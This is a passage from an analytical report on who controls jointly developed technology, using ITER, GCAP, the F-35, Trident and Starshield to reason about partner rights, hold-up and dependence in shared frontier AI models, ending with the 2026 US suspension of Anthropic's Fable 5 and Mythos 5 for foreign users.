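A partner that hopes to learn has only weak rights to background secrets. If one member has a secret process for making superconducting wire, the others have no right to find out how it works, because the owner can meet its obligation by selling them finished wire. This is called black-box supply, in which the recipient gets a working component but may not inspect its internal design. The ITER Organization has stronger rights than the members because it gets a free and permanent licence to use such secrets, including manuals and training materials, to build, run and repair the reactor, provided that it keeps them confidential.

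Companies from non-member countries can get licences to intellectual property created in the ITER project only under rules that ITER's governing council adopts unanimously, so any member can block those rules.

Under Article 7, if two members make an invention together and cannot separate their contributions, they own it jointly and must agree on terms. The annex has no fallback terms if they fail to agree, and national laws differ. An American co-owner of a patent can license it to others without the other owner's consent, while a British or Japanese co-owner needs that consent.

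Under article 9, licences survive when a member leaves or the treaty ends. The main treaty limits the incentive this might give a state to collect the knowledge and leave. No member could leave in the first ten years, the EU as host cannot leave at all, and a member that does leave still owes its full share of the construction cost.

The largest gap is in article 20 of the main treaty, which exempts members from any transfer that would break their own export-control laws. A member could therefore hold an irrevocable licence to a design and never receive the drawings. It could not easily compel the transfer, because disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides agree.

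ITER's members could share rights generously because commercial fusion was decades away. They are also building a single machine, so no member needed the right to modify its own copy. By contrast, each partner in a joint fighter programme will fly its own aircraft for decades and may want to modify them.

### GCAP and Japan's freedom to modify

Britain began planning a successor to the Eurofighter in 2018 and signed a statement of intent with Italy the following year. Japan joined them in December 2022, creating the Global Combat Air Programme. The three countries want the aircraft in service by 2035. BAE Systems, the main British company, told MPs that meeting that date means developing it in half the time comparable aircraft took, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025).

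Japan wanted to avoid repeating its "bitter experiences" of relying on the United States, which Oue (2023), a retired Japanese air force general, describes in *What the trilateral fighter jet program means for Japan*. Oue writes that Japan bought the F-35 without taking part in its development, so it has no access to the technology and has to keep up with whatever updates the Americans make. In 2018 Lockheed Martin offered to combine the F-22's body with the F-35's electronics, but did not guarantee that it would disclose the core F-35 technology, and Japan turned the offer down.

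The Japanese government therefore required that its next fighter have room for upgrades, that Japan be free to repair and update it on its own judgement, and that domestic industry be able to do that work. Richard Berthon, the British official in charge of future combat aircraft, wrote in a Japanese newspaper in 2020 that an equal partnership would give both countries the freedom they needed to modify the aircraft. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Global Combat Air Programme* still lists timely upgrades and a domestic maintenance base among the ministry's requirements.

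The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, created a joint body called the GCAP International Government Organisation. Ministers signed the treaty in Tokyo in December 2023, and all three states ratified it in 2024. The states have equal numbers of representatives on the organisation's steering committee. The organisation's executive arm, the GCAP Agency, manages the programme and signs contracts for all three, whereas in the F-35 programme the United States buys on behalf of the other governments.

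The agency's main supplier is Edgewing, in which BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement each own 33.3 per cent. According to Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026), the company will be the design authority throughout the aircraft's life. Edgewing has its headquarters in Britain and an Italian chief executive, while a Japanese official heads the agency. Separate groups of companies from the three countries are developing the engine and the sensors under contract to Edgewing. Giving the leading role to a jointly owned company avoids the fight over which country should lead that damaged FCAS.

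In April 2026 the agency awarded Edgewing £686 million for work that the three states had previously run under separate national contracts (Liguria Business Journal, *Leonardo, primo contratto congiunto per il Global Combat Air Programme (Gcap)*, 2026). A £4.6 billion contract followed on 3 July. It pays for the end of the concept phase and the start of joint detailed design (Edgewing, *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract*, 2026), and it runs to the end of 2027, Japan's Ministry of Defense announced. Britain has promised £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years (Jennings, *Edgewing awarded full international GCAP contract*, 2026). In October Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin, the first of three (West, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*, 2026).

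The partners have meanwhile argued about sharing technology. In April 2025 Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto told Amante and Balmer of Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan, and urged it to bring down its "barriers of selfishness". He said Italy had removed its own barriers completely and Japan almost completely. Forces News' *UK not sharing tech on Tempest fighter jet project* notes that Crosetto did not name any technology that Britain was withholding. The British Ministry of Defence replied that GCAP was a "leading example of the strength of joint programmes", which did not address the complaint.

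Crosetto repeated the complaint in January 2026 and called British secrecy on the GCAP fighter "madness". According to *‘Madness’: Italy’s Crosetto slams British secrecy on GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026), he had ordered Leonardo to share its own technology first in the hope that others would follow. Italy had just raised its estimate of its own design and development costs from €6 billion to €18.6 billion, so Crosetto had a political reason to show that the country was getting something for the money. His complaint may still be right. He had also criticised partners who want "to defend old legacies", which sounds like a reference to background IP, an area where the treaty gives Italy little help.

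| Question | What the treaty guarantees | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|
| May a partner see technology that GCAP creates? | Partners must support transfers to one another as far as their laws and national security allow | Britain says that joint teams are developing joint IP |
| May it see a partner's background IP? | No provision | Crosetto says Britain is unwilling to share. Britain has not answered in detail |
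| May it modify the aircraft alone? | No provision, though the preamble mentions "freedom of action" | Britain says that the joint venture supports each partner's freedom of modification |
| May it export the aircraft? | Partners must support each other's exports, within the same limits, and consult if one has concerns | Britain is confident that all three will support exports |
| What does it keep if it leaves? | No provision on licences. Duties about costs and secrecy continue | Nothing specific |

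Britain's assurance about modification comes from the government's March 2025 reply to the House of Commons Defence Committee. It is encouraging, but a partner cannot enforce it. The treaty does not rule out modification rights. It leaves more than a dozen matters, including how the steering committee makes decisions, to "further arrangements" between the three governments. The partners may have settled IP in those arrangements or in their contracts with Edgewing. Governments can presumably revise both more easily than a treaty that their parliaments have ratified.

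Edgewing's role as design authority could also limit Japan's freedom to change the aircraft's software, since changes would normally need approval from a company that is two-thirds British and Italian owned. This need not be a serious problem if the partners separate the software that affects flight safety from the parts that any state may change alone, such as weapons and mission software. Saab designed the software of its Gripen E fighter with a similar separation.

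Japan had difficulty exporting because of its own restrictions on arms sales. A March 2024 decision recorded by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat allows the country to transfer finished GCAP aircraft to non-partners, with cabinet approval in each case. Two years later the ruling party was working to relax the general rules further, according to Defense News' *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast tracks export rules for future warplane* (2026). Canada has since joined as an observer, as Adnkronos' *Apertura del programma GCAP al Canada* reports, but it could become a full member only with the consent of all three partners.

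### Why AI strains these rules

States could borrow ITER's annex for a joint AI model, but it would give them much less than it gives ITER's members. A company that patents an invention has to publish how it works, in return for about twenty years of exclusive use. Patents suit AI developers poorly, because a developer could seldom tell whether a rival was using its training method inside a private data centre. Developers therefore keep most of their methods secret, and the annex's weakest sharing rule is the one for secret background IP. The owner can offer the finished item instead, so a partner in an AI project might sign an agreement on sharing IP and receive only access to a model.

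Copying also makes third-party transfer much riskier. A state can pass on a model's weights and still keep them, and nobody can recall the copy. If it gave away a fighter jet, it would lose the aircraft, and the new owner would still need spare parts from the original makers. Before letting a partner hold the weights, the others have to trust its computer security as well as its intentions. They can't rely much on the law if a copy leaks, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a machine produced them.

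Background is also much harder to separate from foreground. Suppose one partner's laboratory starts the joint training run from its own earlier model, and another partner contributes hospital records. The finished weights reflect both, and engineers cannot tell which values came from which contribution. Under ITER's rule for inseparable contributions, the two partners would become co-owners and have to negotiate terms for a model that both were already using. Researchers have tried to remove the influence of particular data from trained models, but the only sure method is to train again without it.

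Before training starts, partners would do better to write down what each is contributing and what the others may do with it. Some developers may object even to this, since a list of their methods would show a rival which ones to investigate.

### A ladder of rights over a model

Who legally owns a model matters less to most partners than what they can do with it. Their possible rights range from remote access, the weakest, to the means to train a successor, the strongest.

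Remote access to a model is a subscription. If a health ministry spends a year checking that a model can safely sort emergency calls, the developer may then replace it with one that scores higher on every test but handles calls about chest pain slightly differently. The ministry needs notice of the change and a right to keep using the old version while it repeats its checks. With those terms, remote access is good enough for a lot of routine work. But if the developer breaks the contract and switches the model off, the ministry will be unable to sort the calls, despite having a strong legal claim.

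Running the weights inside the partner's own facility solves this only if the partner controls its copy. A developer can encrypt the weights and deliver them on hardware that unlocks them after checking a licence with the developer's server. Someone in another country could then turn off the model even though it runs in the partner's facility. The developer has a fair reason to want encryption and a licence check, because unencrypted weights are easier to steal. As a compromise, the partner could hold the keys and the developer could inspect the partner's security. The contract should also state that the copy will keep running, without anyone's approval, if the partners have a dispute.

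Allowing partners to fine-tune the joint model, or train it further on their own material, raises the question of who gets the improvements. Suppose a navy fine-tunes the model on secret sonar recordings, under a licence that requires partners to share any improved version. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so sharing the new weights might leak the recordings. If the navy withholds the weights, its partners don't get the better version of a model they helped pay for. The fairest rule is probably to require partners to share their methods and test results, but not weights trained on secret data.

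Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new data is harmless, so the partners need something like a design authority to review changes to the model. If every change needs its approval, no partner can modify the model freely, but with no review at all, one partner can release a dangerous version of a model associated with all of them. The practical solution, as with an aircraft, is to agree in advance which changes a partner can make alone.

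A state can get broad rights to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without learning how to build one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the licence allowed anyone to run, modify and sell it. A ministry with enough chips could use R1 indefinitely without asking anyone, which is more than many states would get from a formal partnership. But DeepSeek published only an outline of its method and did not release its training data or code. Users learned little about how to make another model, and they had no claim on whatever DeepSeek built next.

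With the training code and data, a partner can study how the developer made the model and try to repeat it. Full disclosure is possible: the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published both for its OLMo models. But a company that has bought a newspaper archive under a licence covering only itself cannot legally pass the archive on, even if it has promised to. The partners would have to buy such data in all their names from the start. The code may also be less useful to a partner with different chips. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, so such a partner would have to rewrite much of Google's software.

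To train a successor model, a partner needs chips, money and experienced people as well as rights to the code and data. A junior partner might hold a permanent licence to both and decide to build the next model with one of the senior partner's rivals. The senior partner could then refuse to license the chips for export, and its companies could forbid their engineers to help. The junior partner would keep its contractual rights but be unable to train the model. It would be safer if it already had chips on its own territory and staff who had worked on the previous model.

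### When a partner leaves

Partners will find it easiest to agree on exit terms before they know which of them will want to leave. The seven states behind the planned EFAI laboratory can still do this, since they have not yet settled their licences.

For the jointly trained model, a workable rule would let a departing partner keep every version that existed on the day it left, for government use only, and give it no right to later ones. The rule would not require the partner to delete its copies, because nobody could check that it had. A state might then join, wait for the model and leave after paying little. ITER's ten-year minimum before withdrawal would be far too long for something that goes out of date so quickly. The partners could instead withhold the weights from each state until it has paid its full share of the training run.

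Who owns a fine-tuned version depends partly on how the partner made it. With a common method called LoRA, engineers leave the original weights unchanged and store their changes in a small separate file. The partner can own that file, but it does nothing without the original model, so its value depends on the partner's licence to keep using that model. If the engineers adjusted all the weights, the same weights contain both the partner's work and everyone else's. A partner that leaves should then be able to keep using the result, but should need the others' consent to sell it or give it away.

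Distilled models are harder to cover in an agreement. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model may contain none of the old one's weights, so a clause about copies and modifications might not cover it. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model's answers to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this, provided that the name of any distilled model released to others begins with "Llama". States could adopt a rule between these, treating distilled models as joint property during the partnership and letting a departing state keep using those it has already made. They would struggle to control models the departing state trains later, because its ministries' files would by then contain many of the joint model's answers.

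The remaining partners also need protection when a state leaves. If that state could withdraw data such as hospital records, the others might have to train the whole model again. Consent to use data in the joint training run therefore has to be permanent. A state that cannot legally give permanent consent should keep its data for fine-tuning its own copy of the model.

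## When a partner is dependent on its supplier

Contractual rights are of little immediate help to a partner whose supply has stopped. A partner is dependent on its supplier if a cutoff would deprive it of something important that would take a long time to replace. Buying from abroad does not by itself make a state dependent. For example, an embargo would have little effect on a government that imported all its office chairs from one country.

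### Where the idea comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) partly to explain how Nazi Germany had gained power over south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1 per cent of Germany's. Both countries gained from this trade, but Germany could have stopped it with little harm to its own economy and Bulgaria could not. Germany also paid above world prices for some crops, which gave Bulgarian farmers more to lose. Hirschman called the resulting power the "influence effect".

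Few economists noticed the book. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, found that it got only one brief summary in a political science journal. Economists have since returned to it, and David Yang and Ernest Liu have built a measure of the power a country can gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They report in Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The measure is based on imports, so it may understate American power in technology, where something cheap, such as a software update, can be very hard to replace.

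Hirschman later criticised his own argument. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he suggested that an unequal relationship may weaken over time because the smaller country gives it far more attention and works hard to escape its dependence, while the dominant country is busy with other things.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They defined sensitivity as what a state suffers from a change before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability as what it still suffers afterwards. Suppose two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable. Similarly, a ministry that loses its AI subscription may face serious disruption at first, but it is not very vulnerable if it can move to a rival supplier within a month.

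These theories mostly concern pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks instead. Firms tend to join the network that other firms already use, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Banks around the world, for example, arrange transfers through a single messaging service, SWIFT. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). A government that uses a hosted AI model is exposed to both, because whoever runs the servers can usually read its requests and refuse them.

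Besides having a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and institutions that can compel the companies to act. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could gather information through its internet firms but had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off. The United States now has export controls for frontier AI, which it used to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026.

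Keohane and Nye expected more hubs to appear and the inequalities to shrink. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs tend to grow stronger, because a challenger has to persuade many users to switch at once. They don't apply this argument to ordinary commodities with many suppliers. It is unclear whether AI models will be more like commodities or more like SWIFT, and the difference will greatly affect how dependent their users become.

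### A simple measure

A rough way to measure a partner's dependence is to multiply what it would lose each month by the number of months it would need to find a replacement. The result is more informative when compared with the supplier's loss.

Suppose a customs service uses a foreign AI system to detect fraud. Without the system, the service would miss €20 million of fraud a month, and replacing it would take 18 months, so the service's exposure is €360 million. The supplier would lose €2 million a month in fees and need six months to find another customer, so its exposure is €12 million. The customs service has thirty times as much to lose, and both sides know this when they negotiate next year's price.

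The customs service could reduce its exposure by keeping a second system partly ready. If this cut the replacement time to three months, its exposure would drop to €60 million, even though it still bought everything from the same supplier.

This measure is a simplification. Losses are seldom the same every month. A stock of spare parts may delay the damage, and a month without air defence does far more harm in wartime. The measure also leaves out how likely a cut-off is. A supplier's government may accept a large commercial loss to pursue another aim, or avoid a small one because its other customers are watching.

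### Hold-up

A supplier can exploit its customer's dependence without cutting off supply. The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out that a buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs a contract but only one afterwards, because by then it has trained its staff and built its equipment around that supplier's product. Since this investment is worth little elsewhere, the supplier can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

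A perfect contract would prevent it by fixing the terms for every possible event. In a 1986 paper on the costs and benefits of ownership, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assumed that nobody can write such a contract. Whoever controls the asset then decides what happens in cases the contract does not cover, and has a stronger position when the two sides renegotiate.

Suppose a partner spends 10 units (say, hundreds of millions of euros) integrating a supplier's system into its own. Continued supply is now worth 16 to the partner. Its fallback, the best it can do without the supplier, is worth 4. For simplicity, assume that supply costs the supplier nothing and that the supplier has no other use for the system.

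The supplier now asks for a new price. An agreement makes the two sides 12 better off than no agreement (16 − 4). If they split this gain equally, the partner gets 6 on top of its fallback of 4, for a total of 10. It has already spent 10, so it nets nothing.

| | Fallback worth 4 | Fallback worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continued supply | 16 | 16 |
| Gain from agreeing | 12 | 6 |
| Supplier's half of the gain | 6 | 3 |
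| What the partner gets | 10 | 13 |
| What it nets after spending 10 | 0 | 3 |

With a fallback of 10, the partner gets 13 and nets 3. It still buys from the supplier and never uses the fallback, but it pays 3 less. If know-how raised the fallback, acquiring it was worth up to 3, even though an auditor might see the engineers as a wasted expense because they have nothing to build.

The know-how is worth more if supply may actually fail. If there is a one-in-ten chance that supply stops whatever the partner offers, the higher fallback is worth 3 in nine cases out of ten and the full 6 in the other, or 3.3 on average. The know-how is also worth more to a weak negotiator. A partner that gets only a quarter of the gain from agreeing would end up with 7 without the know-how, a net loss of 3, and 11.5 with it, so the better fallback is worth 4.5.

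In this example, the supplier loses the extra 3 that the partner gains, which is one reason suppliers guard their know-how. But a partner that expects no net gain may never invest, and then the supplier gets nothing either. A far-sighted supplier might therefore offer some know-how, or a fixed price for many years, to persuade the partner to invest. Fixed prices work better between companies than between states, because no court can easily force a government to keep supplying a weapon. The partner's fallback improves its terms only if the supplier believes the partner could use it.

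### What the F-35 partners can and cannot do

The F-35 fighter is a useful test because its users paid different amounts and got different rights, including different degrees of influence over the aircraft's requirements. Britain, the only first-level partner, contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy and the Netherlands paid roughly $1 billion and $800 million to join at the second level. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey each paid about $110 million to $175 million to join at the third.

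Partners' access to the aircraft's most sensitive software followed a different order. According to evidence given to the UK Parliament, the United States has the most access, followed by Britain and Australia, which share a laboratory on American soil. There they can write and change much of their own mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise and avoid enemy radars. Italy, the Netherlands and Norway also have a laboratory, but with less access. Australia had paid about a seventh as much as Italy, so its close intelligence ties with Washington probably mattered more than its financial contribution. Some researchers have proposed copying these tiers of access for AI.

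No partner got the source code, the human-readable program from which engineers build the aircraft's software. A Pentagon official confirmed this to Reuters in 2009. The partners therefore need American help to make deep changes to the aircraft, however good their own programmers are.

Britain had anticipated this problem. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate it independently. Britain had already spent heavily on development and had no good alternative for its planned aircraft carriers. But it was the programme's most important foreign partner, and a public withdrawal would have embarrassed Washington. In May President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft and so retain "operational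 sovereignty". Britain signed up to the next phase that December.

Britain has only partly achieved this. According to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), its policy is to be able to use the F-35 whenever and wherever it chooses, but it still depends heavily on the Joint Program Office in Washington, which runs the global programme. One requirement for independence is a facility that checks whether each aircraft is still hard to detect on radar. *The NAO exposes the problems of the UK F-35 Lightning Force* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that Britain budgeted £151 million for this facility in 2016 and had not built it nine years later.

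Britain also wanted two European-made missiles, Meteor and SPEAR 3, on its F-35s by December 2024. European Security & Defence reports that neither is likely before the early 2030s. The auditors blame both the global programme and the British Ministry of Defence for the fleet's shortcomings, so Washington is not solely responsible for the delay. Still, the delay shows that Britain's freedom to fly the aircraft does little to help it modify them.

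Dependence also exposes partners to their supplier's ordinary failures. The F-35's users share a pool of spare parts and most repair depots. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 per cent of the time in 2021 but only 44 per cent in 2025. The causes included too few spares, slow repairs and corrosion. Even the United States, the senior partner, depends on Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. Its maintenance crews cannot fix some of the corrosion without contractors, because the Pentagon did not obtain all the technical data it needed. GAO first recommended a plan for obtaining such data in 2014, and the Pentagon has yet to carry it out fully.

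### The alleged kill switch

In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether the United States could disable its allies' F-35s remotely. The Joint Program Office replied in a statement, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence had no indication that one existed, and the Swiss government ruled one out. Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* goes further and describes several countries as having "full sovereign control" of their aircraft.

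The denial of a kill switch is probably true, since Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, found no evidence of one. But the claim of full control is hard to accept, because the same article explains how the aircraft would decline if American support stopped. Many electronic parts are sealed, and users have to send them to designated facilities for repair. A fleet could keep some aircraft flying for a while by taking parts from others, but the ones still flying would be much less useful without fresh mission data, which comes through an American-controlled computer network. Eleven foreign users pay the whole cost of an American unit that prepares and tests this data, but US policy forbids them to run their own tests outside the continental United States.

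The network carries information in the other direction too, including data that the aircraft collect during missions. Several countries have paid for firewalls to withhold some of this data. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the F-35's users are exposed to the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint effect.

A supplier can also degrade a service without cutting it off. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, lost their connection when moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield* reports that Ukraine had recently learned to use fast drones controlled through Starshield to intercept Russia's jet-powered drones, which can exceed 400 kilometres an hour. The interceptors still flew and their terminals still worked at low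 speed, but they could no longer intercept the jet-powered drones.

Sources disagree about who ordered the limit. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) attributes it to the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the order personally, according to The Vanguard USA's *Carney ties Starshield cutoff to deaths in Ukraine*. Musk said that the American military and ultimately the president made such decisions, and President Donald Trump denied ordering the limit. Responsibility was still unclear in late November, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. Ukraine reported that normal speeds returned on 24 October and that the limit was back on 12 November, according to Boserup's *Who Decides Whether Ukraine’s Drones Can Fly?*.

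During the October talks, Ukraine asked for either the old service or an aircraft version with no speed limit and a considerably higher price. Nobody has shown that the higher price was the motive, but a customer that had built its air defence around a service was discussing what to pay to get the same performance back, which is very close to the hold-up example. Ukraine's available alternative, the European OneWeb network, could not yet control fast military drones. Ukraine has since tested its own guidance system.

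A supplier can degrade an AI service more easily than a fighter aircraft, and its partner may find the change harder to notice. An intelligence analyst may not realise that a hosted model has become slightly worse at reading intercepted messages, whereas a drone operator can see that the connection has dropped.

### Israel's exception and Turkey's removal

Israel did not help pay to develop the F-35, yet it can change and repair the aircraft more freely than most of the states that did. Trevithick and Rogoway describe Israel as the only user that may operate outside the American computer network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently. It still has to get spare parts from abroad.

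Israel got these terms partly because it has strong political support in Washington. Its skills probably helped too. Israeli companies had spent decades fitting their own electronics to American fighters, so Israel could ask for specific rights and use them immediately. A state without such companies would have gained little from the same rights.

Turkey was in a weaker position than its contribution suggested. It was a development partner in the F-35 programme, planned to buy 100 aircraft, and made hundreds of different parts. When it received Russian S-400 air defence missiles in 2019, the United States removed it from the programme with the support of other partners. The United States feared that the Russian system would collect information on the F-35. Turkey could not even receive aircraft it had already paid for.

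The Pentagon estimated that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in expected work, while moving that work elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. Turkey's estimated loss was therefore at least 15 times the US cost, not counting the aircraft. Turkey's workshare did not get it any aircraft, but it did keep Turkey on as a supplier for about three more years while Lockheed Martin found replacements for Turkish parts.

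Turkey had begun work on its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, before the expulsion, and the prototype first flew in February 2024. It uses American engines, so Turkey will need American export licences until it has an engine of its own. Even so, the United States has been discussing Turkey's return to the F-35 programme. The Kaan may have helped Turkey's case, although the United States has other reasons to want better relations.

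### Firing Trident and keeping it working

Britain can use its nuclear force independently but depends on the United States for upkeep. Britain builds the submarines and the warheads, though the warheads contain some American components. The Trident II D5 missiles are American. Britain draws them from a pool shared with the US Navy, which services them at Kings Bay in Georgia.

Only the British prime minister can authorise a British missile launch, and the crew needs no American code or permission, so an American president who objected could not block it. In 2006, the House of Commons Defence Committee called this "independence of operation" and distinguished it from "independence of acquisition", which Britain gave up and France kept.

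The Trident Commission, a cross-party group, concluded in 2014 that Britain's nuclear force would probably last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all cooperation. People outside government cannot check this judgement well, because the condition of the missiles and the stock of spares are secret. If it is right, Britain could respond to a sudden crisis without asking anyone, but could not sustain the force through a long dispute with Washington. Designing a replacement missile would take much longer than the existing ones would last.

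In return, Britain saved a great deal of money. It contributed to research and development by paying a surcharge of about 5 per cent on what it bought, whereas France has paid to design every missile it uses.

Britain's own know-how helped it get these terms. British scientists worked on the wartime atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped nearly all sharing of nuclear secrets, even with allies. Britain continued alone, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" by themselves, and only Britain qualified. Britain then used American designs instead of developing all its own, so the main benefit of its years of independent work was a better deal with its supplier.

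The next episode fits the hold-up model less well. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own Blue Streak missile as a nuclear weapon and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt. Two years later the United States cancelled Skybolt, mainly because it worked badly. Britain had almost no fallback, and by the arithmetic above it should have got very little. Instead, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President John F. Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris, a better missile launched from submarines. Kennedy did not want to humiliate a close ally or bring down its government. The comparison should therefore include the supplier's political losses, although they are hard to measure and can disappear after an election.

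A state that controls its own copy of a model's weights is in a similar position to Britain with its missiles. It is free to use what it has but relies on the supplier for a replacement, and it will need one much sooner than Britain will need new missiles.

### When dependence is worth accepting

Dependence is often cheaper than independence, sometimes much cheaper. Justin Bronk, a British specialist in air power, estimated that a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and "vast investment" to create. In *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme*, the National Audit Office judges the aircraft far superior to any earlier British one and finds significant economic benefits. It also puts the whole-life cost at £71 billion, compared with the ministry's £18.76 billion, because it includes personnel and infrastructure. A national aircraft would need these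 too, so the higher figure is not an argument for building one.

The cost argument fails if the supplier can raise the price once the partner has given up its alternatives, or if what it delivers gets worse. A buyer that compared prices in 2021 would not have expected the American fleet to be grounded more than half the time by 2025. A fair comparison should therefore include the cost of maintaining a fallback.

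Specialisation is a related benefit. Britain does not have to make every part of a fighter, so its companies can concentrate on what they do best, such as the Rolls-Royce lift fan that lets the F-35B land vertically. Specialising makes sense for a state as long as its partners find its speciality hard to replace. It works badly if all the junior partners give up the same ability and rely on the same supplier for it, because none of them can then help another when supply stops.

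Allies may also have good reason to trust each other. The United States has supplied Britain with nuclear missiles for about sixty years, under presidents who disagreed with British governments about many things. The United States also has a reputation to protect, because cutting off one customer alarms the rest. After the Starshield limit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned about relying on an ally "that may change their view". TGRT Haber's *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin* reported in November 2026 that Canada was still reviewing its F-35 order.

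But reputation restrains a government only if it values its reputation more than what it hopes to gain from the cut-off. Trust is also a poor basis for very long commitments. Britain expects to fly the F-35 until 2069, and Americans will hold eleven more presidential elections before then. Frontier AI is easier in this respect because a partner can reconsider its supplier every year or two, provided it has not built everything around one company's model.

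The last argument is that suppliers need their partners too. The US Marine Corps relies on a British lift fan for its F-35Bs, and every participant affected by a change to the programme's cost-sharing rules must consent to it. Insinna (2019) reports in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* that, according to Pentagon documents, problems with the aircraft became so serious that two partners threatened to leave. Such a threat is most effective early, while the partner can still buy something else. Mutual need protects a junior partner less when its own losses would come first. If the Marines had a year's stock of lift fans and Britain had a month's mission data, Britain would have to settle long before the Marines.

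A state that decides to reduce its dependence also has to choose where to start. Bronk acknowledged that F-35 buyers rely on the aircraft's American data and network, but argued that this was not the main problem for countries whose satellites, targeting and munitions were also American. Canada's main alternative to the F-35, the Swedish Gripen, has an American engine and would be difficult to connect to the air defence system Canada shares with the United States. Canada has also ordered C$2.3 billion of military satellite communications from a Canadian company, Telesat, which has booked SpaceX rockets to launch the satellites. The purchase is still worthwhile, because each satellite needs a rocket only once and Canada will need communications every day. A state that trains its own AI model on imported chips makes a similar trade-off, except that it will need more chips for every new model.

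## Allies' access to American frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable AI models and gave its closest allies no more warning than anyone else. These allies were customers who had not helped develop the models and had no right to keep a copy of the weights. They spent much of that summer asking for access they had assumed they could buy.

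### The suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software before attackers can use them.

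Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm in Washington on a Friday. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

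*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order behind the suspension as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a complaint in the House of Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

Accounts differ on whether Britain asked for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House all weekend, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The New York Post also reported that Britain asked and was refused. But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у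 США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. British officials may have raised the matter without asking formally. The refusal is less doubtful, and it covered the whole G7, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

On 15 June, at the G7 summit in Évian, France, several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the partners could have been countries or companies. The summit ended two days later without agreement on the scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

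### How access returned

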